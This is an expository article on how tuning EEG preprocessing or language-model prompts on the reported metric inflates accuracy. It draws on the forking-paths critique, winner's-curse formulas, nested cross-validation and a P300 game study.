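# Tuning preprocessing on the reported metric: the forking-paths critique and AI benchmark scores

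## The forking-paths critique and how accuracy is estimated

Tuning preprocessing on the reported metric means trying different ways of preparing data, keeping the one that gives the best score and publishing that score. It is common in decoding brain signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a decoder is a program that infers from such a recording what the person saw, heard or intended to do. Before training a decoder, an analyst must decide which frequencies to keep, how many samples per second to retain and which stretch of time around each event to cut out. Several options are usually defensible. If the analyst tries a few, keeps the one with the highest accuracy and reports that figure, the analyst has used the same data to choose the preprocessing and to measure the decoder's accuracy.

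The statistical critique of such choices is called forking paths. A forking path is an analysis choice that depends on the data, so that different data would have led to a different analysis, even if the researcher ran only one. Such choices can make a result look stronger than it is, even when nobody intends to cheat. People who evaluate AI language models make comparable choices about the wording of the prompt, the software that runs the model, and the rule for marking its answers. They sometimes make these choices using the same questions that produce the published score. The critique may well apply to them too, but it was developed for p-values and first needs to be adapted to benchmark scores.

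### One test, many possible tests

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05, so someone who studies pure noise should get a significant result about once in twenty attempts. That rate holds only if the researcher would have done the same calculation whatever the data had looked like.

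Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that much published psychology fails this condition. A slightly edited version appeared in American Scientist as *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014). In their simplest example, a researcher believes that political context affects how well people do mathematics, so Democrats should do better when a short test is set in a health care context and Republicans when it is set in a military one. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, the researcher can say that women are more sensitive to context. If neither sex shows it clearly but the two differ from each other, that also fits the hypothesis. In each case the researcher runs one statistical test, has a decent reason for it, and can truthfully say that they didn't search through the data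 for a result.

A simplified version shows how the p-value goes wrong. Suppose context has no effect on anybody. The researcher plots the results, sees which sex shows the stronger pattern, and tests only that sex. The men and the women are different people, so the two possible tests are independent, and each has a 5% chance of being significant. The test the researcher runs will be significant whenever either would have been, so the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, although the paper will report the 5% standard.

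Gelman and Loken express the distinction in symbols, where *y* is the data, *φ* is the full set of analysis choices and *T* is the resulting test. The researcher computes T(y; φ) if the choices are fixed beforehand and T(y; φ(y)) if the data shape them. In the second case the researcher still runs only one test, but its form would have changed with the data. Outright fishing means computing the test under many values of *φ* and reporting the best result.

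According to the 2014 version, a single test chosen after seeing the data has the same effect as deliberate fishing. This seems too strong as a general claim. If the researcher had picked the sex with fewer missing answers, and missing answers were unrelated to the result, the false-positive rate would have stayed at 5%, because the chosen test would have been no more likely than the other to come out significant. How much a fork inflates a result depends on how closely the basis for the choice is tied to that result. Choosing a filter because it raised accuracy is therefore about as harmful as a fork can be, whereas choosing it because the recording contains mains hum is fairly harmless.

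The critique faults researchers for what they would have done had their data been different. Gelman and Loken admit that this may seem unfair, but answer that anyone who uses a p-value already accepts this kind of reasoning, since a p-value is itself a statement about data that never arose. They also doubt researchers who insist that they would have done the same thing regardless, and ask why those researchers didn't register their plan in advance if it was fixed.

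### p-hacking, open search and a single analysis

The word "p-hacking" tends to cover several kinds of conduct. Sometimes a researcher deliberately reanalyses the data until a p-value drops below 0.05 and hides the failures. But a researcher can also try many analyses and report the best one with no sense of wrongdoing. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, described exploring alternatives and reporting what "worked" as common and accepted practice, and the choices involved are now called researcher degrees of freedom. They simulated random data and let an imaginary researcher choose which outcome to analyse, when to stop collecting data, which extra variables to control for and which experimental conditions to report. With two correlated outcomes and the option of averaging them, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 9.5%. Three independent tests would have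 raised it to about 14%. Results from analyses of the same data are mostly correlated, so trying ten settings rarely gives ten independent chances of a false positive.

The researcher in the mathematics example ran only one analysis, but the choice of analysis depended on the data. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers in this position know they did neither. A 2018 post on Gelman's blog, *people are missing the point on wansink*, adds that these terms lead critics to accuse honest people of cheating, and lead honest people to conclude that their methods must be fine. Tuning a decoder or a prompt is usually a case of open search, in which analysts try several settings, keep the best one and often say so, without feeling that they are doing anything wrong.

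Forking paths can arise from data processing as well as from the choice of statistical test. In another post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman answers Michael Wiebe, a doctoral student in economics who had proposed separating flexibility in which comparison to make from flexibility in how to process the data. Gelman sees little difference, since both leave the researcher with several possible results. The 2013 paper gives a good example of flexibility in processing. The psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and called this standard practice in their field. A very similar study, published in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest, while one health website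 that Gelman and Loken consulted put the most fertile days at 10 to 17. If the red shirts had clustered on different days, another window would have looked just as standard. An EEG analyst faces much the same choice when deciding which milliseconds after a stimulus to keep.

Gelman and Loken expect multiplicity to cause trouble mainly where effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy, and they say it would not be a huge problem with large effects and plenty of good data. They also point to running the fixed analysis again on new data, a check that does not require reconstructing the forks. The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl did this with their own finding that political extremists see shades of grey as closer to black or white. They estimated from the original result that the repeat had about a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = 0.59.

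### Rubin's objection

The psychologist Mark Rubin argues in several papers that the forking-paths problem is narrower than it looks. Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, begins by accepting the calculation behind the critique. Three forks (whether to drop a questionnaire item, transform the scores or add a control variable) give eight possible tests, and Rubin puts the resulting false-positive rate at 33.66%. This is 1 − 0.95⁸, which treats the eight tests as independent and counts an error if any of them would have given a false positive, so it is better read as an upper limit. Rubin objects that this rate describes an imagined long run in which researchers repeat the study on new samples and take whichever path each sample suggests. That long run matters in the Neyman–Pearson school of testing, which uses a significance threshold to limit the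 error rate over many repetitions. Rubin argues that tests nobody ran are irrelevant to someone who follows Ronald Fisher and reads a p-value as evidence from this one sample, or to a Bayesian, who updates a prior belief on the data in hand.

Rubin goes further in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2024), which discusses a mock result from Simmons and colleagues. In that result, people who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than people who heard another song. The effect was significant with a control for father's age (p = 0.040) but not without it (p = 0.33). Rubin argues that these are tests of two separate statistical hypotheses, each with its own 5% error rate, and that hiding one test doesn't change the error rate of the other. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), Rubin compares this to officials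 testing twenty athletes for drugs and announcing only the one positive result, which doesn't change the reliability of that athlete's test.

The analogy works for twenty different athletes, but someone who tries twenty settings on one data set is more like an official who tests a single athlete twenty times and files only the positive sample. Rubin would answer that each setting defines a different statistical hypothesis, which is formally true. But the reader wants to know whether songs make people younger, and the hidden result is relevant to that question. Rubin concedes that selective reporting can mislead people about the substantive claim, and denies only that the problem should be called an "inflated error rate". The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose account of testing Rubin opposes, holds that an impressive result does little to test a claim if the search was likely to produce one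 by chance.

Nor does giving up p-values make the difficulty go away. Gelman and Loken consider Daryl Bem's experiment on extrasensory perception, in which students guessed on which side of a screen an erotic picture would appear and were right 53.1% of the time over 100 sessions. With no prior opinion about the true rate, a Bayesian calculation gives a probability of over 99% that it lies above one half. Gelman and Loken object to the prior, given the poor record of earlier attempts, and also to the input: a proper Bayesian analysis has to take in all the data, including the comparisons that Bem did not highlight. (Three registered attempts by Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, to repeat another of Bem's experiments all failed.)

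So Rubin has a point about which error rate applies to which statement. That point is a much weaker defense of a reported accuracy, because reporting an accuracy normally implies that the system will do about as well on new data, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

### Training, validation and test data

Bem's 53.1% is an accuracy, the share of guesses that were correct. For a decoder, the accuracy that matters is on new cases, and the standard way to estimate it is to split the data into three sets. The analyst fits the decoder's internal parameters on a training set and compares settings, such as filter bands, on a validation set. The analyst then measures the final accuracy on a test set that was not used in either step.

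The reason for the last step is that the test score is correct on average if the decoder and all its settings are fixed before anyone looks at the test set. Any one score will be off by some amount, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high. For *n* independent test cases and a true accuracy *a*, the typical size of the error (the standard error) is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 3.2 percentage points for 200 trials and a true accuracy of 70%.

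EEG experiments seldom produce enough trials to set a third of them aside, so analysts often use cross-validation. With 200 trials, they might make five parts of 40, train a decoder on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The reported accuracy is the average of the five scores. Every trial contributes to the estimate, and no trial is scored by a decoder that trained on it. Because each decoder trains on only 160 trials, the average tends to slightly underestimate the accuracy of a decoder trained on all 200.

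Cross-validation in this plain form protects against a decoder that has memorised its training data, but not against an analyst who tunes the preprocessing on the cross-validated score. If someone runs the whole five-part procedure under ten filter bands and keeps the best average, every trial has influenced the choice and no untouched data remain. Nested cross-validation and the lock box exist to supply such data. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, a comment on the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, Gelman lists cross-validation among the methods that people can twist, even inadvertently, to create the appearance of strong evidence.

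A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The developer has trained the model on other data, so the whole collection works as a test set. People almost always take the score as an estimate of how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. The score can be inflated as an estimate, but not as a record of how the model did on the benchmark's own questions. With 500 questions and a true rate of 80%, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.8 points. The estimate applies to one configuration, meaning one complete set of choices (preprocessing for a decoder; prompt, surrounding software and scoring rule for a language model). Changing the configuration changes the quantity being estimated.

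### From p-values to accuracy

Gelman and Loken's notation carries over with little change when accuracy replaces the test. Let Â(c) be the score of configuration *c* on the data in hand, and A(c) its expected score on fresh data from the same source. Â(c) equals A(c) on average if the configuration was fixed in advance, but generally not if somebody chose it because it scored well on those same data. For a configuration *ĉ* chosen that way, the difference Â(ĉ) − A(ĉ) is the selection inflation. The meaning of "fresh" has to be settled in each case. New trials from the same volunteer and trials from a new volunteer are both fresh data, but a decoder may do far worse on the new volunteer for reasons unrelated to tuning.

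Suppose a decoder scores 68% under the default filter band and would score the same on fresh trials. The analyst tries other bands on the original trials, and the best one reaches 74%, but it scores only 71% on fresh trials. Three points of the six-point gain are a real improvement, so the analyst was right to switch. The forking-paths critique applies only to the other three points, which are luck.

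Researchers usually used a p-value to judge whether there was any effect at all, and an analysis whose choices depended on the data could leave that question unanswered. But a reported accuracy can be too high even when the decoder works or the model is better than its rival. For both brain recordings and benchmarks, researchers need to establish by how many points the reported accuracy exceeds what the same configuration would score on fresh data.

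## How picking the best-scoring setting inflates the score

Suppose an analyst tries 20 prompts for a language model on the same 500 questions, and all 20 are equally good: each would get 70% right on an endless supply of similar questions. On these 500, one prompt may score 68% and another 73%, because the sample happens to contain more questions that suit the second prompt. If the analyst publishes the highest of the 20 scores, it will almost certainly be above 70%, even though the analyst made no grading errors.

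In symbols, the score of configuration *k* on the data in hand is its expected score on fresh data plus noise:

Â(k) = A(k) + σZₖ

Here σ is the standard error of one score, and Zₖ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With many questions, Zₖ closely follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The noise averages zero for a configuration fixed in advance. But if the true scores are all equal, the top-scoring configuration is simply the one with the largest Zₖ, and the largest of several numbers centred on zero tends to be positive. The expected selection inflation for the best of *K* configurations is therefore:

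E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

The multiplier κ in front of σ grows slowly with the number of configurations, *K*. With independent noise, it is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.03 for four, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the same formula to developers who test several versions of a model and publish the best score. A common approximation of κ is √(2 ln *K*), but Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn that it works only for large *K*. For four configurations it gives 1.67, which is about 60% too high.

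*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) gives a simpler argument that doesn't need the normal distribution. If the errors in *K* estimates are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic, the most optimistic one overstates performance with probability 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 97% for five settings.

### Sample size and agreement between settings

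With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, a score has a standard error of 2.05 points. The best score from 20 independent configurations will be too high by an average of 1.87 × 2.05, or about 3.8 points, so the analyst should expect to publish 73.8%. For a brain-signal decoder with a true accuracy of 60%, tested on 200 trials, the standard error is 3.46 points, and the best score from 20 independent versions will be about 6.5 points too high on average.

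The number of items affects the inflation more than the number of settings tried. Quadrupling the items halves the inflation, whereas going from 20 settings to 100 raises it by only about a third. An analyst who tried a few settings on a small data set may therefore get a more inflated score than one who tried a hundred on a large one.

These figures are too pessimistic for most real tuning, because they are calculated as if the noise in one configuration's score were unrelated to the noise in another's. If it were, two prompts that are each right 70% of the time would differ on 42% of the questions (210 out of 500), with one right and the other wrong. But rewordings of a prompt usually succeed and fail on mostly the same questions.

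To allow for this, let ρ be the correlation between the noise in any two scores, and split the noise into a part *C* that all configurations share and a part Uₖ that belongs to one of them:

Zₖ = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Uₖ

If the sample contains many easy questions, *C* raises all 20 scores by the same amount. It does not affect which configuration wins, and it averages zero over repeated samples. Only the separate parts Uₖ contribute to the inflation, which becomes κσ√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the inflation by 0.32, reducing it from 3.8 points to about 1.2 in the benchmark example and from 6.5 to about 2.0 in the decoder example.

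Few people know the correlation between their configurations, but anyone who has kept per-item scores can count how often two configurations disagree. For configurations of equal accuracy, the inflation equals κ√(q/2n), where *n* is the number of items and *q* is the share on which one configuration is right and the other wrong. In the benchmark example, a correlation of 0.9 means disagreement on about 21 of 500 questions. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, and the per-item variances they found correspond to a rewrite and its predecessor disagreeing on roughly 3% to 20% of items. If that range holds between any two of 20 equally good prompts on 500 questions, the inflation is between 1.0 and 2.6 points.

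*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when models have equal true scores, the winner's inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of benchmark items, whatever the correlation between the models. The paper derives from this a rule for how many items a benchmark needs. For the 20 prompts, the rule requires about 7,300 questions to bring the inflation below one point if the noise is independent, and about 730 if the correlation is 0.9.

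On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, the inflation is an estimated 0.9 points for the two systems tied at the top of a list of 173. The formula for 173 independent, equally good systems would give nearly 5 points. The estimate is lower because the actual systems are correlated and differ in ability.

### A search on pure noise

Varma and Simon tested the effect on artificial data in which no measurement truly differed between two groups. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 20 samples per group and 6,000 simulated gene measurements per sample. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into groups) cannot have a true error rate below 50% on such data. They tried a range of settings for each classifier, kept the setting with the lowest cross-validated error, and tested the resulting classifier on 20,000 new samples.

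The error on the new samples was 50%, the rate expected by chance. But the lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids (which assigns a sample to the group whose average it most resembles) and 41.7% for a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between the groups). An author who reported those results as accuracies would have claimed 62.2% and 58.3% for classifiers that did no better than chance. The lowest cross-validated error was more than 20 percentage points too low in 22% of the data sets for shrunken centroids and 25% for the support vector machine.

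The formula gives a rough idea of why the bias was no larger. For 40 samples and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 7.9 points, so a bias of 12.2 points is what the best of about ten independent settings would produce, and 8.3 points is what the best of about four would. Both searches covered a whole range of values, but neighbouring values give nearly the same classifier. (The comparison is only approximate, because cross-validated errors aren't independent from one sample to the next.)

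Varma and Simon then used nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire search inside each round of an outer cross-validation, and the optimism disappeared. For shrunken centroids the estimated error was now 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. A likely reason is that leaving out one sample makes its group the smaller one in the training data, so the classifier favours the other group. Varma and Simon attributed the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but the data were pure noise, so the true error is 50% however many samples the classifier trains on.

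According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between cross-validation for choosing a model and cross-validation for assessing it. Varma and Simon's experiment later showed how much harm ignoring the distinction could do in small samples. A subsequent simulation study of models that predict the activity of chemicals from their structure, *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, also found that the error estimates used for choosing a model were untrustworthy, while those from the outer loop were unbiased.

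### Splitting a gain into improvement and luck

In practice, some settings really are better than others, which makes the winner's curse milder. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for a choice among three options whose estimates contain independent noise. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's true value falls below its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. This expected shortfall drops to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which made the curse appear to fade faster than it does. The curse fades because noise seldom changes the order of options that are far apart, so the option with the highest score is usually the best one, and luck inflates its score little, if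 at all.

A wide spread of scores across configurations does not by itself mean that the best score is inflated. Suppose three prompts are tested, each with a standard error of 2.05 points. If their true scores are spaced about 6 points apart, the gap between best and worst will be around 12 points, but the top-scoring prompt's score will exceed its true score by only 0.14 points on average. If the three are equally good, the gap will average 3.5 points and the top score will be 1.7 points too high on average. A 12-point change in a benchmark score between prompts is therefore strong evidence that the prompt matters, but very weak evidence about how much of the best score was luck.

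Hu and Tang provide a formula for separating the two. Suppose the true scores of the candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and each observed score also contains noise of its own with standard deviation *e*, leaving aside any noise that all of them share. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is then κ√(s² + e²). Of that lead, the real share is:

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

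The remaining share, 1 − h², is luck. With 20 prompts, 500 questions and a noise correlation of 0.9, *e* is 0.65 points, and the lead divides as follows (in rounded percentage points).

| Spread of true scores (*s*) | Winner's measured lead over the average prompt | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.2 |

As the measured lead grows from 1.2 points to 7.6, the amount of luck in it falls.

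An analyst can estimate the split without new data. Disagreements between prompts give *e*, and the standard deviation of the observed scores is √(s² + e²), so the analyst can solve for *s*. If the 20 observed scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and *e* is 0.65, about 70% of the winner's lead is real. This is a form of shrinkage, which pulls an extreme estimate back towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. *The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a post on Gelman's blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's original paper and a similar one Gelman co-wrote a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which rests on the same idea.

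The calculation assumes that true scores are normally distributed, and Hu and Tang found that it gives the winner too much credit when a few candidates are very bad. One terrible prompt widens the spread of scores and so raises the estimate of *s*, but it doesn't show whether the best prompt is really better than the second best. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few items. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead remained on held-out items.

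Analysts usually report a gain over a default setting rather than over the average candidate. If they fixed the default in advance, its score is right on average, so the reported gain includes all of the winner's selection inflation. Even a single alternative can inflate the gain if the analyst keeps it only when it scores higher. Hu and Tang work out the case of a change that makes the true score worse by exactly one standard error of the comparison. The change still beats the default in 16% of samples. In those samples, the measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the analyst records an improvement of about half a standard error and adopts a worse setting.

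Which differences count as real also depends on the claim. A company that will always run its model with the winning prompt can expect to keep the 7.4 real points in the last row of the table. But if the company presents the score as the model's ability under any sensible prompt, those points are part of the overstatement too, since other users won't have that prompt. Messing takes this wider view and counts variation between prompts, and between the language models that act as judges, as measurement noise. More items or votes reduce sampling noise but not that variation.

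### Searches that learn from the scores

The formulas so far assume a list of candidates fixed before anyone sees a score. In practice, people look at the scores, change the best prompt a little and try again on the same items. This can produce adaptive overfitting, in which repeated decisions based on test scores fit the test set even though no model trains on it.

In an extreme example, coin tosses produce 100 sets of answers to 500 yes-or-no questions. The best set will score about 55.6%, as the formula predicts. But if we reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answer each question by majority vote of all 100 sets, the combined answers will score about 64%. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time on these particular questions, and the vote adds up those small advantages. The combined answers will still score 50% on fresh questions. Both methods use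 100 scored attempts, but the vote raises the inflation from under 6 points to about 14 because it combines information about the test items from every score.

Ordinary tuning exploits a test set much less efficiently, but a prompt derived from one that scored well by luck can inherit some of that luck. Hu and Tang examined two programs that search for better prompts. GEPA revises earlier prompts and reuses the same validation items to decide which to keep. Where it badly overstated its gains, the overstatement was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the fixed-list formula predicts. MIPROv2 writes its list of instructions at the start, and in one comparison with 16 validation items it overstated its gain by 5.5 points, against a prediction of 9.0. The programs also differ in other ways, so these results suggest, but don't establish, that adapting prompts to earlier scores increases the overstatement.

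Reusing the same items can also make a search less likely to accept a new prompt. If the current prompt scored well partly by luck, a new one has to beat that inflated score. In Hu and Tang's own loops, the gains recorded after the first change were less overstated than the formula for fresh items implied. However, the search may also reject a real improvement because an earlier prompt got lucky.

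A long search can also make the tuned model worse. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 cases and tuned a classifier on each in small steps, each of which lowered its cross-validated error. The average true error also fell at first, but after about 30 to 40 steps it began to rise while the cross-validated error kept falling. The later steps were fitting the settings to chance features of each data set instead of the underlying problem.

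Tuning more settings can improve the score used for tuning while making test error worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple version of their classifier, which used one scale setting for all the inputs, with a flexible version that had a separate setting for each input. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a data set called heart, with 13 inputs, the flexible version scored better on the measure used for tuning, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. The simple version had significantly lower test error on most of their 13 data sets. Choosing the top scorer from a fixed list is normally better than choosing at random, however inflated its score, but this may not hold when the search for a higher score continues.

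Cawley and Talbot conclude that when a score is used to choose a setting, low noise is at least as important as lack of bias. An estimate that is too high by the same amount for every setting still picks the right one, whereas an unbiased but noisy estimate may not. A published accuracy needs to be both unbiased and low in noise.

### What a tuned score should estimate

A reader may take a tuned score as a statement about one particular configuration or about the method that found it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate the configuration that won on the sample used for searching from the procedure "tune with budget *B*, then deploy the result". The procedure's expected score is the average of A(ĉ), the winner's expected score on fresh data:

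θ(B) = E[A(ĉ)]

The average here is over new development samples and the search's random choices, so it covers every winner the same procedure might have returned. Without a search, there is only one possible configuration, so reporting its score is unambiguous. After a search, someone about to deploy the winning prompt needs A(ĉ), while someone deciding whether prompt tuning is worth the money needs θ(B). The winner's observed score, Â(ĉ), is too high on average as an estimate of either.

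The 20 equally good prompts show how misleading the observed score can be for the latter decision. With independent noise, the reported accuracy will rise from 70% with one prompt to about 72% with four, 74% with 20 and 75% with 100. The true curve, θ(B), stays flat at 70%, even though the reported scores look like steady progress when plotted against the budget.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this optimism on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, while testing their reporting protocol, SIREN. Averaged over models and budgets, the best observed score was about 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Part of that gap probably reflects the real advantage of a good prompt over an average one rather than luck, because the reference is an average over a shortlist of prompts in which a prompt that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that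 the gap can reflect the choice of reporting rule as well as estimation error.

Cawley and Talbot examined a common way of tuning classifiers on a popular collection of data sets, which came with up to 100 ready-made splits into training and test data. To save computing time, many researchers tuned their classifiers on only the first five splits, took the median of the five tuned values for each setting, and used those medians on every split. The splits overlapped, so some test cases influenced the tuning. But when Cawley and Talbot repeated the procedure on artificial data with no overlap, it still gave lower error rates than tuning afresh on each training set, because the median of five tuned values varies less than any one of them. Without the overlap, the score is accurate for a classifier with those settings, but it overstates the performance of tuning on one training set, which is what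 a user with one data set would do.

Cawley and Talbot found no significant difference between three classifiers when all were tuned afresh on every split, but one came out significantly better when it alone used the shortcut of taking the medians. They also found that choosing the settings once on all the data and cross-validating afterwards lowered the estimated error on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. These reductions are small compared with Varma and Simon's 8 and 12 points, which came from only 40 samples of noise, but on many of the data sets they were as large as the typical difference between competing classifiers.

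## Filter bands, decimation and epoch bounds in EEG decoding

In *Raccoons vs Demons*, Goncharenko, Grigoryan and Samokhina (2020) published EEG recordings from 61 people who played a virtual-reality game with their brain signals, and explained how they chose the preprocessing. The game relies on the P300, a rise in scalp voltage that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something they were watching for. In the training part, five numbered raccoons jumped in random order while the player counted one raccoon's jumps. In the main part, demons replaced the raccoons, and the player chose which one to count.

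The decoder has to work out which animal the player is counting. For each jump, it estimates the probability that the EEG contains a P300. After every animal has jumped ten times, it adds up the probabilities for each animal and picks the one with the highest total. Goncharenko and colleagues call this sequence an act, and their main measure was the share of acts decoded correctly, because that is what a player notices. With five animals, guessing would be right one time in five. They also tracked several measures for single jumps. Plain accuracy is misleading there because four jumps in five are non-targets, so a decoder that never detects a P300 is right 80% of the time.

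### What each step does to the signal

Decimation lowers the sampling rate by keeping every *n*-th sample. The amplifier in the game took 500 samples per second from each of eight electrodes, so keeping every 35th sample leaves about 14.3 per second. Before dropping samples, the analyst has to remove fast activity with an anti-aliasing filter, because a fast wave looks like a slow one when the samples are too far apart. At 14.3 samples per second, a 10 Hz brain rhythm gives the same values as a 4.3 Hz wave, and no later processing step can separate the two.

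A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies between a lower and an upper cut-off. The lower cut-off (the high-pass part) removes slow drift. LibreTexts' *Exercise Filtering Out Low Frequency Drifts from the EEG* shows a recording in which most channels drift by well over 100 microvolts in 400 seconds, mainly because of electrical potentials in the skin. The brain's response to a single event is on the order of microvolts. The upper cut-off (the low-pass part) removes fast activity such as muscle noise and mains hum.

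Clipping limits extreme values, which can come from a loose electrode or a sudden head movement, so that a few samples don't dominate the data. Scaling subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Finally, the analyst cuts the recording into epochs, one for each jump. Each epoch has a left and a right bound, measured in milliseconds from the event, and the decoder receives only the samples between them. A right bound that is too early cuts off part of the P300, while one that is too late adds samples that contain mostly noise.

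These choices also determine how many inputs the decoder has. An epoch of 600 milliseconds at 500 Hz contains 300 samples per electrode, or 2,400 numbers for eight electrodes. Decimating 35-fold leaves about 70. Goncharenko and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each player and considered 250 epochs enough to train one. With so few examples, learning from 70 inputs is much easier than learning from 2,400.

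### The sweeps in *Raccoons vs Demons*

Goncharenko and colleagues noticed that earlier papers used similar filter bands, sampling rates and epoch lengths without explaining why. They decided to find values by cross-validation. They varied one setting at a time, held the others at levels they considered reasonable, and plotted the final accuracy for several classifiers.

Accuracy fell once decimation went beyond 35-fold. Goncharenko and colleagues took the sampling rate at that point, about 15 Hz, to be the highest frequency at which the P300 occurs. This is too high by a factor of two, because a sampled signal can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate (the Nyquist limit). Data sampled at 14.3 Hz contain nothing above about 7 Hz, so the sweep suggests that these classifiers needed only the activity below that frequency. The mistake matters little in practice, since an upper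 cut-off of 15 Hz would merely keep some activity that the decoder didn't need.

Even the 7 Hz figure may depend on the software. Goncharenko and colleagues used the SciPy library's decimation function, whose documentation recommends several passes for factors above 13 with the default filter type. They do not say whether they decimated by a factor of 35 in one pass or several. If they used one, some of the decline may have come from filter errors rather than missing brain activity.

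Removing frequencies below 0.2 Hz was crucial, but accuracy was much the same for any lower cut-off from 0.2 to 1 Hz. Goncharenko and colleagues also report a loss of quality with the right bound of the epoch at 600 milliseconds. Their wording leaves unclear whether accuracy dropped as they lengthened the window to that point or as they shortened it. Shortening seems more likely, because researchers commonly measure the P300 between 300 and 600 milliseconds, and an earlier bound would cut into it.

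Goncharenko and colleagues used final accuracy, the reported metric, to guide their preprocessing sweeps, and the paper describes no test set that was kept out of them. However, they were looking for the smallest representation of an epoch that would not make accuracy worse, and this rule produces much less selection inflation than picking the setting with the highest accuracy.

Suppose that all the settings up to 35-fold decimation are equally good and that their scores contain independent noise. The analyst accepts the most extreme setting whose score is no more than one standard error below the true common level. Because this rule rejects very unlucky scores, the accepted score will be too high by 0.29 standard errors on average, however many settings the analyst tries. Choosing the highest of 20 scores would make it too high by 1.87 standard errors on average.

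Under this rule, chance affects the chosen value more than the accuracy. An unlucky score at 30-fold decimation could have ended the sweep early, and a lucky one at 40-fold could have extended it, but the accuracy would hardly have changed in either case. The 35-fold figure is therefore a rough estimate of where accuracy begins to fall for these players and classifiers, and the 0.2 Hz and 600 millisecond values are similarly rough.

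Repeating the sweeps with some players held out would show how much luck contributed to their results. The repeat might have to start from the original files, because MOABB, a software library for benchmarking brain–computer interfaces, lists the data set with 60 players instead of 61 and a warning of "major unresolved issues".

### Twelve confidence scores

A later choice in the same paper is closer to ordinary tuning. Wrong decisions in the game frustrate the player, so Goncharenko and colleagues wanted the decoder to refuse doubtful cases, play a "misfire" animation and ask the player to try again. For this they needed a confidence score for each act and a threshold below which the decoder would refuse. They compared 12 scores, all calculated from the animals' totals. Some used a single figure, such as the largest total or the median. Others measured how far the largest total was ahead,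 such as by subtracting the mean, the median or the second-largest total from it.

The best candidate was the largest total minus the median. It raised accuracy by 5% while rejecting 12% of acts, and the paper reports these figures as the method's result. Here the analysts did pick the top performer and report its result on the same data they used to compare the candidates.

There was less room for luck than 12 separate scores would allow. When the number of animals is fixed, the sum and the mean of the totals rank all acts in the same order, so they count as one score. "Largest minus mean" and "largest minus the mean of the others" also count as one, because with five animals the second is always exactly 1.25 times the first. That leaves at most ten distinct scores, and several of those must agree on most acts, since an animal that leads the median by a wide margin usually leads the mean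 by a wide margin too.

The paper also gives some evidence that the gain is mostly real. Goncharenko and colleagues trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, to predict which acts the decoder would get wrong, and plotted the five-fold cross-validation results. When between 10% and 25% of acts were rejected, the simple scores did about as well as the trained classifiers, with gains of 4% to 9%. If the winning score's advantage were mostly due to chance, it would probably have beaten the classifiers on the same data.

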